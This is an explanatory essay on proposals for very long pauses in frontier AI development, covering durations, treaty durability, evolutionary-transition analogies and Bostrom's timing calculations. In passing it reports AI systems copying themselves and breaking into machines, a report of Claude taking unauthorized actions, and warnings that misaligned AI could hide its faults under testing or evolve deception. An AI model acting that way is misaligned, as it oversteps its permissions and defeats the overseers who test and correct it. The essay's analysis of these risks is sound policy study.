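# Very long pauses in AI development: the case for them, whether they could hold, and the institutions they would need

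## What a very long pause on AI would be

A very long pause on AI is a proposed halt of decades, centuries or more to the development of AI systems stronger than existing ones. Supporters argue that machines more capable than people could escape human control, that nobody yet knows how to prevent this, and that the world should wait until somebody does. Critics answer that waiting would deprive people of the medicine and wealth that AI could bring, and that only an intrusive worldwide authority could sustain a long halt. Most calls for a halt have asked for months or years, but a few writers have proposed longer ones. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has suggested a few centuries, because he regards AI as a change on the scale of the evolution of multicellular life.

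### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work that produces stronger ones. The frontier keeps moving, so a government that wanted to freeze it would have to pick a capability level and a measurable proxy for it. A pause in this sense stops only the development of stronger systems and leaves existing ones in use.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some proposals would stop AI development well short of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would stop progress before AI can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues fear that AI with this ability could lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. *The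 possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) instead discusses "advanced AI", which Barnett defines as any AI that can automate nearly all human intellectual labour at a running cost below $25 for roughly an hour's worth of thinking. AI could meet this definition without being superintelligent, so a pause that blocked only superintelligence might still allow it.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. This is difficult partly because a modern model's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automated training process rather than written by a programmer. According to Scher and colleagues, no one can adjust the weights by hand to give a system a particular goal, or say with certainty how it would act in situations unlike its training. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI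 researcher, warns in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that a misaligned system that understood its own situation might hide the fault for as long as hiding it was useful, so its developers could test it, find nothing wrong, and discover the problem too late.

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. According to Scher and colleagues, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (a 4 followed by 24 zeros). Training runs of that size need large numbers of expensive, specialised chips, which few factories can make. Most plans for a pause therefore try to count and control chips.

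*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose work Barnett cites, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. At that pace, a result that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take about 10<sup>20</sup> in ten years. The estimate is uncertain and covers only one branch of AI, but even at a much slower rate, a fixed cap on compute would restrict AI development less each year.

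### Pause, moratorium and ban

A *pause* is a halt of any length to the development of stronger frontier AI. A *moratorium* is a pause that continues until someone with the authority to lift it decides to do so. A *permanent ban* is meant to keep the technology out for good and makes no provision for being lifted.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, uses "pause" more narrowly, for a halt after which development resumes automatically. In an interview recorded in July 2026, he told Robert Wiblin that he prefers a moratorium because humanity has established neither the safety nor the legitimacy that creating superintelligence would require. The difference matters if, for example, the United States and China run an agreement together and cannot agree on whether AI has become safe. Development would resume if the agreement had an expiry date, whereas under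 a moratorium it would stay stopped, possibly for far longer than either government had in mind when it signed.

For the same reason, a moratorium can become a permanent ban without anyone choosing one. Barnett gives the examples of human cloning and human germline editing (changing genes that children inherit). Many countries restrict both, and it is unclear whether they will ever lift those restrictions.

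People who call for a pause also disagree about how much it should stop. In the discussion under Barnett's essay, one critic wanted a moratorium that would turn into lasting restrictions on dangerous systems, with regulators allowing particular kinds of AI once experts had judged them safe. The critic compared this to a ban on nuclear weapons tests that still allows laboratory work. Barnett replied that he did not object to good permanent rules, but that a moratorium ordinarily means not building the technology at all until the moratorium ends. The disagreement is partly about what "moratorium" means, but it affects the argument because many of the drawbacks Barnett attributes to an indefinite pause come from blocking all advanced AI. A system with a working approval process would avoid some of them.

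Slowing AI development is another separate policy. According to *Deconfusing pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a moratorium is meant to prevent human-level AI for the long term, while slowing is meant to allow more time for safety research or better governance. Governments can slow AI with ordinary regulation and economic measures, and they can begin without an international consensus. A moratorium would need cooperation between states on an unprecedented scale.

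Real proposals combine slowing and pausing. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published as a recommendation in July 2026, is mostly a slowdown but includes a pause.

### The proposed lengths

One length that comes up in the debate is a million years. Barnett attributes it to the philosopher William MacAskill, and the likely original is a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018). Set beside the other proposals, it looks like this:

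| Length | Who and when | What would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | Future of Life Institute, open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model |
| About five years | AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A*, July 2026 | Progress beyond the level of top human experts, from the mid-2030s to 2040 |
| Decades | Scher and colleagues, draft agreement, November 2025 | Progress towards superintelligence, until developers can build it safely |
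| Centuries | Geoffrey Miller | AI development, while researchers work on alignment |
| A million years | William MacAskill, 2018, as Barnett reports him | Irreversible choices about humanity's future; AI itself would continue |

The last row does not belong with the others, because MacAskill was not proposing a period without AI. He was describing what he calls the long reflection, a time in which humanity, already safe from extinction, works out what it ought to value before it does anything it cannot undo. "Perhaps it's a period of a million years or something," he told the interviewer. He hoped that AI systems would do moral philosophy during the reflection and put arguments to people, who would make the decisions themselves, at least at first. He expected humanity to have dealt with the problem of getting AI to do what people want before then. He also thought it very unlikely that events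 would go this way. Barnett's essay presents the long reflection as something to complete before building human-level AI, and so turns a loose remark about ethics into a proposal for a million-year pause, which nobody in the table has made.

Miller's suggestion of a pause lasting centuries can be taken more literally, because he did propose that length. But he has also conceded that the world may not be able to impose such a pause, and said that his main aim was to get people thinking about AI on an evolutionary timescale.

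The durations in the middle rows are expectations more than fixed terms. Scher and colleagues set no end date. They would hold superintelligence back until the critical problems of alignment are solved, and their guess at how long that will take is "potentially decades". Plan A's pause lasts five years in one scenario, but the plan would let it run on indefinitely if alignment were still unsolved in 2040, according to the Kokotajlo interview. The six months in the 2023 letter was a minimum. The proposals often set a condition for ending the pause, so its length depends on how hard alignment proves to be.

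The longer a pause is meant to last, the lower its chance of surviving to the end. Its *hazard rate* is the chance that it ends in a given year, if it has survived until then. An imaginary treaty with a constant hazard rate of 2% a year has a 0.98<sup>*t*</sup> chance of lasting *t* years. Its chance is 90% for five years, 36% for fifty, 13% for a century and about two in a billion for a thousand years. For an even chance of reaching a thousand years, the hazard rate would have to fall to about 0.07%, or one in 1,400, a year. Real hazard rates need not stay constant, and an agreement that survives its first decade may well become safer. Still, a treaty reliable enough for a five-year pause would be close to useless for a pause of several centuries.

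Plan A calls for finishing early mainly because the deal between the United States and China could fall apart, which Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes as the biggest risk of going too slowly. Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, concludes that the two countries should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two. Someone who thought that a treaty could be made much sturdier, or that alignment will take much longer, would have reason to plan for a longer wait.

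### How an indefinite pause could come about

Barnett defines an indefinite pause as a set of legal restrictions on the development of advanced AI that prevent its spread for more than ten years beyond the date at which it would have spread under laissez-faire. The restrictions must also have no fixed, predictable expiry date, though they need not last forever. Barnett thinks such a pause could well happen, but he opposes it. He thinks it would probably do more harm than good, and that keeping it up for more than a few decades might require a global police state.

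The ten years are counted from the date when advanced AI would have spread without any restrictions, which nobody can observe. If that date were 2032, a regime would have to hold advanced AI back beyond 2042 to qualify, whether the law was passed in 2027 or in 2031. Plan A would probably not qualify. It delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040, but by the mid-2030s it allows AI at the level of top human experts, which would meet Barnett's definition of advanced AI.

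Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. This was a personal judgement, made in 2023 without a model, and the range is too wide to commit him to much. It is also almost no guide to the chance of a pause as long as Miller has in mind, because a regime that collapsed after fifteen years could satisfy the definition. At the hypothetical 2% annual hazard rate used above, a pause that had already lasted ten years would have a 16% chance of reaching its hundredth. Even the top of Barnett's range would then imply only an 8% chance of a pause lasting a hundred years.

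He sees three ways such a pause could arise. In one, governments openly write it into law out of a general fear of AI, similar to today's fear of human cloning.

Another begins with a temporary halt that governments keep extending. Barnett's example is Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and eventually phased out all its nuclear plants. He expects a halt on AI to be extended in the same way, for two reasons. First, if companies must prove that a new system is safe before the halt ends, he doubts that they could do so within decades, or perhaps even centuries, because a system might hide its intentions under close examination. Second, computing power that nobody is allowed to use for training would accumulate during the halt, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in capability. A cautious government would take that risk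 as a reason to wait longer.

The remaining route is for regulators to set requirements so strict that nobody builds advanced AI, even though doing so stays legal. Barnett compares this to nuclear power in the United States, where companies are allowed to build new plants but total capacity has been nearly flat since 1990.

The extended halt has the best argument of the three, because it doesn't require any government to want an indefinite pause at the outset. The argument is weakest in assuming that the first halt will hold long enough for anyone to extend it. Germany could phase out its own reactors whatever its neighbours did, but a country that halts AI alone may see a rival go ahead, which would put pressure on it to resume.

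### What a long pause would need

No pause on frontier AI is in force in December 2026. The nearest thing to one was partial and voluntary. Anthropic stopped training in some environments while it improved its monitoring and security, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September. Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a general pause only if it is a verifiable global freeze that includes China. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in July that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

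In June, Anthropic said that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). These conditions might be enough for a pause of a year or two.

A pause of decades or centuries needs much more, beginning with a reason to wait that still holds after the first ten years. That reason might be the size of the change AI would bring, or a reduction in risk large enough to outweigh what people lose by the delay, and it is stronger if there is useful work to do in the meantime. The parties then have to decide whether to stop only large training runs or also chip manufacturing and the research that makes training cheaper. Inspectors have to detect a *breakout*, a secret or open return to forbidden development by one of the parties, while other states still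 have time to respond. Governments need reasons to join and stay in, and a way to ensure that cheaters lose more than they gain. The arrangement has to outlive the people who negotiated it, as some past restraints on technology and some very old institutions have done, and its designers may have to improve on that record. Finally, somebody has to be able to end the pause, by a test that the parties accept, without setting off the race that the pause was meant to prevent.

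## AI as a major evolutionary transition

Geoffrey Miller argues for waiting centuries because of the size of the change he expects from AI. He compares it with the *major evolutionary transitions*, a small set of events that produced new kinds of evolving units or new ways of passing on information. If the comparison holds, it could be a reason for a long pause, since the change would look just as large after ten years of waiting. Several biologists have since developed the comparison in more detail, and their advice differs from Miller's.

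### The theory of major transitions

The biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith set out the theory in *The major evolutionary transitions* (1995). They saw no theoretical reason why lineages should become more complex with time, and no evidence that they generally do. Yet animals are more complex than single-celled organisms, and cells with a nucleus are more complex than bacteria. The two biologists suggested that a few changes in how organisms store and transmit information might explain this.

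Their original list had eight entries, which *Early evolution without a tree of life* reproduces. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, cut it to seven. He merged the first compartments and the first chromosomes into one transition, folded the origin of sex into the origin of cells with a nucleus, and added plastids, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis. In simplified form, the revised list is:

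| Transition | What came together | New way of storing or passing on information |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | Free genes in shared compartments | Genes enclosed in cells, later on chromosomes |
| Genetic code | Networks of cooperating molecules | A code that links genes to proteins |
| Cells with a nucleus | Different kinds of cell | A genome divided among cooperating compartments |
| Plastids | A cell and another cell that it engulfed | The same, with some genes moving to the nucleus |
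| Multicellular bodies | Cells that stay together and divide the work | Inherited states that make cells with the same genes differ |
| Eusocial animal societies, such as honeybees | Animals in colonies where only some reproduce | Signalling and social learning |
| Human societies with language | Large groups of people who are not close relatives | Language with complex syntax |

In most of these cases, units that could once reproduce alone came to reproduce only as part of a whole. The mitochondria that power human cells descend from free-living bacteria but would die if returned to the wild, as Mark Pagel noted in *Selfish rebels in a parliament of genes* (Times Higher Education, 1995), his review of the 1995 book. A part that has long reproduced within a whole may lose the ability to reproduce outside it, which Maynard Smith and Szathmáry call "contingent irreversibility".

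The parts also have to stop competing in ways that damage the whole. A gene that spreads at its neighbours' expense could wreck the cell that carries it. Chromosomes reduce this danger by linking genes so that they replicate together. When a selfish gene does appear, mutations elsewhere in the genome often evolve to suppress it. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* lists other ways of aligning the parts, such as growing each new body from a single cell, so that all its cells are genetically almost identical. Szathmáry adds that not every transition has all of these features.

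Biologists distinguish *fraternal* transitions, in which similar units join, from *egalitarian* ones, in which different kinds of units join. Multicellular bodies arose through fraternal transitions, and cells with nuclei arose through an egalitarian one. A union of people and AI would have to be egalitarian, so kinship could not keep the partners cooperating.

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, use a stricter test than Szathmáry's. They count something as a new kind of individual only if its parts can no longer replicate separately and have very little conflict among them. Human societies are on Szathmáry's list but fail both parts of this test. AI that transformed how people store and pass on knowledge might also count as a transition in the broader sense, even if people and machines remained as separate as people and books.

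The whole series took about 3.5 billion years, or one transition every 500 million years on average. That average measures the gaps between transitions, and a single transition may have been far quicker. The length of the gaps may have little to do with how hard the steps were. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose that the Earth's surface was at first unfit for some of the steps on the way to humans, including animals and cells with a nucleus, and that much of the time passed before conditions became suitable. They offer this as a testable alternative rather than a settled result.

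### AI as an evolving population

In April 2026 Szathmáry applied the theory to AI with Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Their article in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, is about what they call evolvable AI, meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Evolution can happen without DNA, as long as things are copied, the copies have heritable differences, and those differences affect which copies spread.

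Developers already copy AI models, vary them and keep the variants that perform well, so much depends on who does the selecting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, describes two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people choose which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In the "ecosystem" scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment without human control, and the ones that spread best become common. The researchers draw on decades of digital evolution experiments to argue that the ecosystem scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

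Their argument does not depend on superintelligence. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they point out that the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects without any intelligence. AI systems and people also use some of the same resources, so a population of systems that copy themselves efficiently would eventually take things people need.

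They also argue that imperfect control makes the problem worse, because it selects for whatever escapes it, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. If a safeguard blocks 999 of every 1,000 unauthorised copies, a thousand copies survive out of a million attempts. If those copies survived because of some heritable trait, the safeguard will work much less well against their descendants. Breeding AI under human control is also dangerous. Farmers bred animals that were easier to manage, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could make systems better at deceiving the people in charge of them.

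Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude from this that the reproduction of AI must remain under "absolute and complete" central human control. They also want regulators to treat variants of a model as genetic material, and to change the pressures on AI so that deception brings no advantage.

This policy differs from a pause on frontier AI, which would leave existing systems in use. If those systems could evolve, they could do so throughout a century-long freeze at the frontier. A very long pause would therefore need to control copying as well as the training of stronger models, and "absolute" is a demanding standard over such a period. If the chance of a serious escape were only 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one over three hundred years would be about 26%.

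The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the danger is further off than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suppose. In earlier work, he and Simon Friederich compared AI development to domestication. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it, and that people who direct it can select for docility and obedience. Even a ruthless market need not favour selfish machines if customers want obedient ones. Friederich and Boudry accept, however, that superintelligent systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

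Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders can go wrong too. As AI systems grow more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. This is a good reply to the comparison with domestication. Cattle breeders also judge animals by their behaviour, but an AI system, unlike a bull, might work out what it is being selected for.

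Boudry has the stronger argument on timing. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems broke into vulnerable machines to do so. They concede that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though it would allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. To evolve, a lineage also needs heritable variation and enough time outside human control for selection to act on it.

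Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle as worded in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. But they go well beyond the declaration when they claim that the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Rules on autonomous copying may well be cost-effective, but supporters and critics of a pause lasting centuries disagree about whether it would be, and the principle cannot settle that dispute.

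Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the warning but find it too vague to enforce. They want regulators to ask whether a system can become a lineage, and they list five things to check:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in the copies
- whether it can vary them, for instance by rewriting or fine-tuning
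- whether rewards, benchmarks or market success favour some variants over others
- whether it has access to the outside world, such as cloud computers or robots

Developers of high-impact systems would have to keep records of descent for all these components, and no system would be allowed to deploy itself unsupervised or acquire cloud computing on its own. An inspector could check whether these rules were being followed, but could not check whether control was "absolute and complete".

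None of this shows that a major transition has begun. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), grants that AI systems are growing in scale and complexity, and that teams of AI agents make it less clear what counts as a single AI. But similar changes happen in ordinary evolution, on a smaller scale. Brooks would call it a major transition if a new realm of intelligent life emerged, or if people and machines united closely enough to form a new kind of individual.

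### Humans and AI as one individual

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg discussed the possibility of such a union in PNAS in 2025. They model it on the cell with a nucleus, which began as an association between two microbes. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reprints the opening of their article, where they ask the reader to imagine an AI system spread through the world's institutions that advises people and mediates between them. The system does not reproduce, but it persists, learns from people and shapes what they do. Competition between human groups could then favour those that had integrated it most closely, until selection acted on people and AI together.

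In the resulting individual, people would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would be the centre for information. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partners, their careers and their education. People who rely on AI for memory and decisions may find it harder to manage without it. Hochberg does not think such a transition is necessarily a threat, because in many earlier ones the parts lost their autonomy but formed more stable kinds of organisation. People might be more worried than he is, because they would be the parts that lose autonomy.

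An obvious gap in the analogy is that the two microbes were independent lineages before they merged, whereas people make AI. Rainey (2026) tries to close this gap in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (*Comptes Rendus Biologies*). He argues that a new individual can also form when a lineage produces a component from within and that component becomes part of how the lineage reproduces. He calls this an *autogenic* transition and warns that people could easily miss one, because the new component would at first look like just a product or tool.

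Most things that lineages produce never get that far. Duplicated genes stay inside the organism, and language has reshaped human evolution without creating a new kind of individual. Transmissible cancers go further. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumour cells have escaped their original body and now live as separate lineages that pass from host to host, but they remain parasites. Rainey points to experiments with microbes in which cells that exploited a group later came to act as its reproductive cells, so cells that start by exploiting a group can in principle become part of a new kind of individual.

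For AI, he considers three routes:

| Route | How it would work | Would the human–AI pair reproduce as a unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting infrastructure | AI persists and improves without reproducing, and changes which people and groups succeed | No |
| A separate AI lineage | AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves, then become dependent partners of people | Possibly |
| Inheritance | Children receive AI systems derived from those their parents used | Yes |

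Rainey places today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on the first route because developers retrain and update them but they do not reproduce independently. The inheritance route is his clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Rainey (2023) had already illustrated it in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* with a society whose institutions give each child an AI copied from the parents' devices. A reliable rule for passing on the AI would be enough, without it entering anyone's genes.

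The transition might happen faster through companies, which vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a portable AI system held all of a company's routines and accumulated knowledge, the owners could copy it to a new site and hire staff to work with it. The market would then favour whichever combination of AI and business produced the most faithful copies, and people would keep their jobs insofar as they complied with the system.

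Rainey also warns that the founders of a transition do not necessarily end up in charge of it. Two microbes combined to form the cell with a nucleus. One gave rise to the nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion, lost most of its genes and came under the nucleus's control. People could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they built the AI.

This describes what would have to happen, and Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey does not predict it will. People and AI are nowhere near meeting West and colleagues' two conditions for being a single individual. People can live and have children without AI, and their interests can diverge from those of the systems they use.

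A pause would do little to stop a merger of this kind, because it would come about through growing dependence on AI, and people can become dependent on systems that already exist. This hardly matters during a five-year pause, but three centuries would cover about twelve human generations and far more generations of companies, which might be enough for selection to start acting on humans and AI as a combination. Anyone who wants a pause of centuries because of Rainey and Hochberg's scenario would also have to limit how societies use the AI they already have.

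### From slow evolution to a slow policy

Miller used the comparison more loosely. In the online exchange with Manuel Del Río in which he conceded that a pause of centuries was unlikely, he said such transitions normally take hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of years. He thought it useful to consider AI on that timescale rather than that of a technology company's quarterly profits.

This is hard to fault as a plea to think further ahead. The corresponding argument for a pause of centuries would be roughly that AI is a major transition, that major transitions take a very long time, and that people should therefore take a very long time over AI.

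The premise that AI is a major transition is unproven, and Brooks doubts it and Rainey is cautious about it, but it could become true. If it does, the transition could be much faster than biological ones. Those were slow partly because of how organisms reproduce. A change that takes a million generations takes about 114 years in a microbe that divides every hour, but 25 million years in an animal with a generation of 25 years. Biological evolution also depends on random mutations for useful variants, whereas AI systems could pass on what they have learned and improve by design, which is why Steels finds the potential speed of their evolution "deeply alarming". Even in living things, the early stages of a transition can be quick, since microbes have evolved simple multicellular life cycles in laboratory experiments. And if Mills and colleagues are right, some of the long delays occurred because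 the environment was not yet habitable.

So the biological record does not show that a transition to AI would be slow, and it shows even less about how slow people should make it. The time before the first animals was not a period of deliberation, as a pause would be. A government deciding how long to wait needs to know how quickly researchers can solve alignment, how quickly institutions can adapt, and what people lose in the meantime, and none of these depends on how long multicellular life took to evolve.

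Miller's figures also do not support a pause of centuries. The shortest span they suggest is about a thousand times longer than three hundred years, so a pause based on them would have to last at least hundreds of thousands of years. Miller did not ask for one that long, which suggests that "centuries" came from some sense of what people could conceivably manage rather than from evolutionary biology.

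Two other features of the transitions apply to AI better than their length does. One is that they are hard to undo. If people came to depend on AI as mitochondria depend on the cell, later generations could not choose to go back, so there is a case for deciding before that happens. This reason would be as strong in the two-hundredth year of a pause as in the first. It supports a moratorium that is lifted only when a demanding test is met, but it does not determine how many years the test should take. It also does not show that the change would be bad. Farming is hard to undo because people could not feed eight billion without it, but few would want to give it up.

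The other feature is the need to restrain competition among the parts. West and colleagues found that active repression of competition played a fairly minor role at many key points, so this need is weaker support for strict central control than it first appears. How the groups formed mattered more. In every lineage that made the full transition to multicellular life, daughter cells stayed together after division, so the group consisted of close relatives with little to compete over. Where cells of mixed origin come together, as in slime moulds, they have remained able to live apart.

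Different species can cooperate through rewards and punishments. Some plants give more food to the more useful bacteria in their roots, and squid expel bacteria that fail to glow. But West and colleagues do not count these partnerships as major transitions, because the conflict persists and the host has to keep imposing sanctions. If the comparison holds for AI, building systems whose interests match people's would be more stable than policing systems whose interests do not. The states and companies in a pause would similarly be rivals held together by sanctions, so they should expect to need inspections and penalties for as long as the pause lasts.

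### Hanson's view of AI as descendants

The economist Robin Hanson considers the same long history as Miller and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He regards advanced AI systems as humanity's descendants, since people make them and train them on human culture. Descendants normally replace their ancestors, and they often hold values that their ancestors would have disliked. The values of most people alive today would appal their ancestors of a thousand years ago, yet few people wish those ancestors had been able to prevent the change. On this view, replacement by AI would continue the same pattern, and a long pause would be an attempt by one generation to stop its successors from differing from it.

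The history of the transitions supports this less than it might seem to. New levels of organisation have generally not replaced the old ones. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* points out that simpler and more complex forms come to coexist, and Szathmáry remarks that one can still regard the Earth as a planet dominated by bacteria and other cells without a nucleus. Newcomers are more dangerous to older forms when both need the same resources, which is the situation Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear.

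The comparison with children is also too weak to support Hanson's argument. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, and they usually have some say in how their children turn out. AI could displace people who would otherwise have gone on living and having families of their own. The fact that replacement is normal would not make it acceptable to them, just as the long history of conquest does not make conquest acceptable to the conquered.

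Hanson's argument does show a limit to what a pause of centuries could preserve. Human values would keep changing while AI development was paused, and after three hundred years the people deciding whether to lift the moratorium might share few values with those who imposed it. The pause could ensure that humans made that decision, but it could not guarantee that its founders would have approved of the choice.

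## How long a delay is worth

A pause gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but while it lasts, people go on dying of disease and old age, and civilisation stays exposed to pandemics, wars and other dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has weighed the gain against these losses twice. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that a small gain in safety could justify a delay of more than ten million years. In 2026 he counted only people who are alive now, and found that the best delay was usually a few years. The results differ because of whose losses he counted, and a short formula shows how much that matters.

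### Counting everyone who might ever live

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom compared the loss from such a catastrophe with the loss from reaching a great future late. A civilisation that spread through the reachable galaxies could last for billions of years, so a delay would lose a small part of that future, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it.

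Suppose the future would last a billion years and every year of it would be equally good. A delay of ten million years then loses 1% of that future. Raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point adds 1% of it in expectation, which offsets the loss. If humanity has only an even chance of having that future to begin with, the break-even delay rises to about 20 million years, because the years lost to the delay might never have happened anyway.

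Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, lists four assumptions behind this argument and finds none of them overwhelmingly compelling:

- Twice the resources are twice as good.
- Existing people are replaceable, so it would not matter morally if they all died painlessly and others carried on their work.
- A civilisation that starts late is worth as much as one that starts early.
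- A benefit counts the same however far off it is.

The case for a long delay depends little on the assumption that value grows in proportion to resources. If value instead levels off as a civilisation grows, losing the last 1% of its future means losing less than 1% of the value, so a long delay sacrifices even less. Levelling off does weaken a different claim, that the future is so vast that the interests of people now alive hardly count.

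Discounting has a much larger effect. If a benefit loses 1% of its weight for each year people wait for it, a one-point gain in safety justifies a delay of only one or two years. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting, since it makes a death in 500 years matter far less than a death today simply because it happens later.

Barnett's best objection is to the idea that a late civilisation would be worth as much as an early one. People who worry about giving AI slightly wrong values usually think that human values are fragile. If so, Barnett argues, those values could also deteriorate over millennia of cultural and biological change. Even if the expected value of the future fell by only 1% every thousand years, a one-percentage-point gain in safety would justify one or two thousand years of delay instead of ten million. Values might also improve, as MacAskill hopes they would during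 a long reflection, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the changes cancelled out over ten million years.

The ten-million-year figure also assumes that the percentage point is a net gain, after subtracting the risk that something else destroys humanity during the delay. If those other dangers carried a risk of one in a thousand a year, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving even ten thousand years. So the 2003 argument shows that delay in itself does almost no harm to future people and that what matters is how it affects the chance of catastrophe, but it doesn't establish how long to wait.

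### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) drops the assumption that people are replaceable. He takes a person-affecting view, which considers only what would be best for people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive would die during a century-long delay unless medicine changed radically. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

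His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Worldwide life expectancy is about 73 years and the median person is a little over 30, so he estimates that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. He assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

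Nearly all of that tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's life, the threshold would be 33%.

People can also wait for a safer launch. In the timing model, the average person's risk of death stays at 2.5% a year (one in 40) until the launch, and safety research cuts the risk of a catastrophic launch by a fixed percentage each year. Bostrom's formula gives these best delays:

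| Launch risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

In the middle row, both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. If a 50% risk falls by 1% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die. If the risk halves every year, most of it is gone within four years. The longest delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow, and even these last decades rather than centuries. Never launching is best only when the risk is above 97% and researchers cannot reduce it.

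In this model, people who care less about the distant future should wait longer. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as only about 33 years, and one of 40 years counts as about 18. People then have much less to gain from superintelligence, and the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching drops from 97% to 44%. With a 50% launch risk that falls by 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. The effect can reverse if life after superintelligence would be far better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better life soon.

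Bostrom also accounts for people who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Their caution makes the best delays somewhat longer but does not change the overall pattern.

Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful late, when developers have a system they could deploy but haven't yet. Researchers could then test the real system and use its abilities in their own work, so he expects safety to improve very quickly for some weeks or months, then more slowly. On these assumptions, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years, and in many cases it is worth hurrying to the point where it can begin. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Clark, in *Import AI 445*, remarks that critics might liken this to catching a falling knife, since stopping too early wastes the pause and stopping too late is fatal. To follow Bostrom's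 advice, a government would need to know when AI was about to become dangerous and have the power to stop it quickly.

In a further version of Bostrom's model, the launch risk is unknown and researchers run tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, so the best delay depends on the test results and is not fixed in advance. This is closer to a moratorium with a test for lifting it than to a pause of fixed length.

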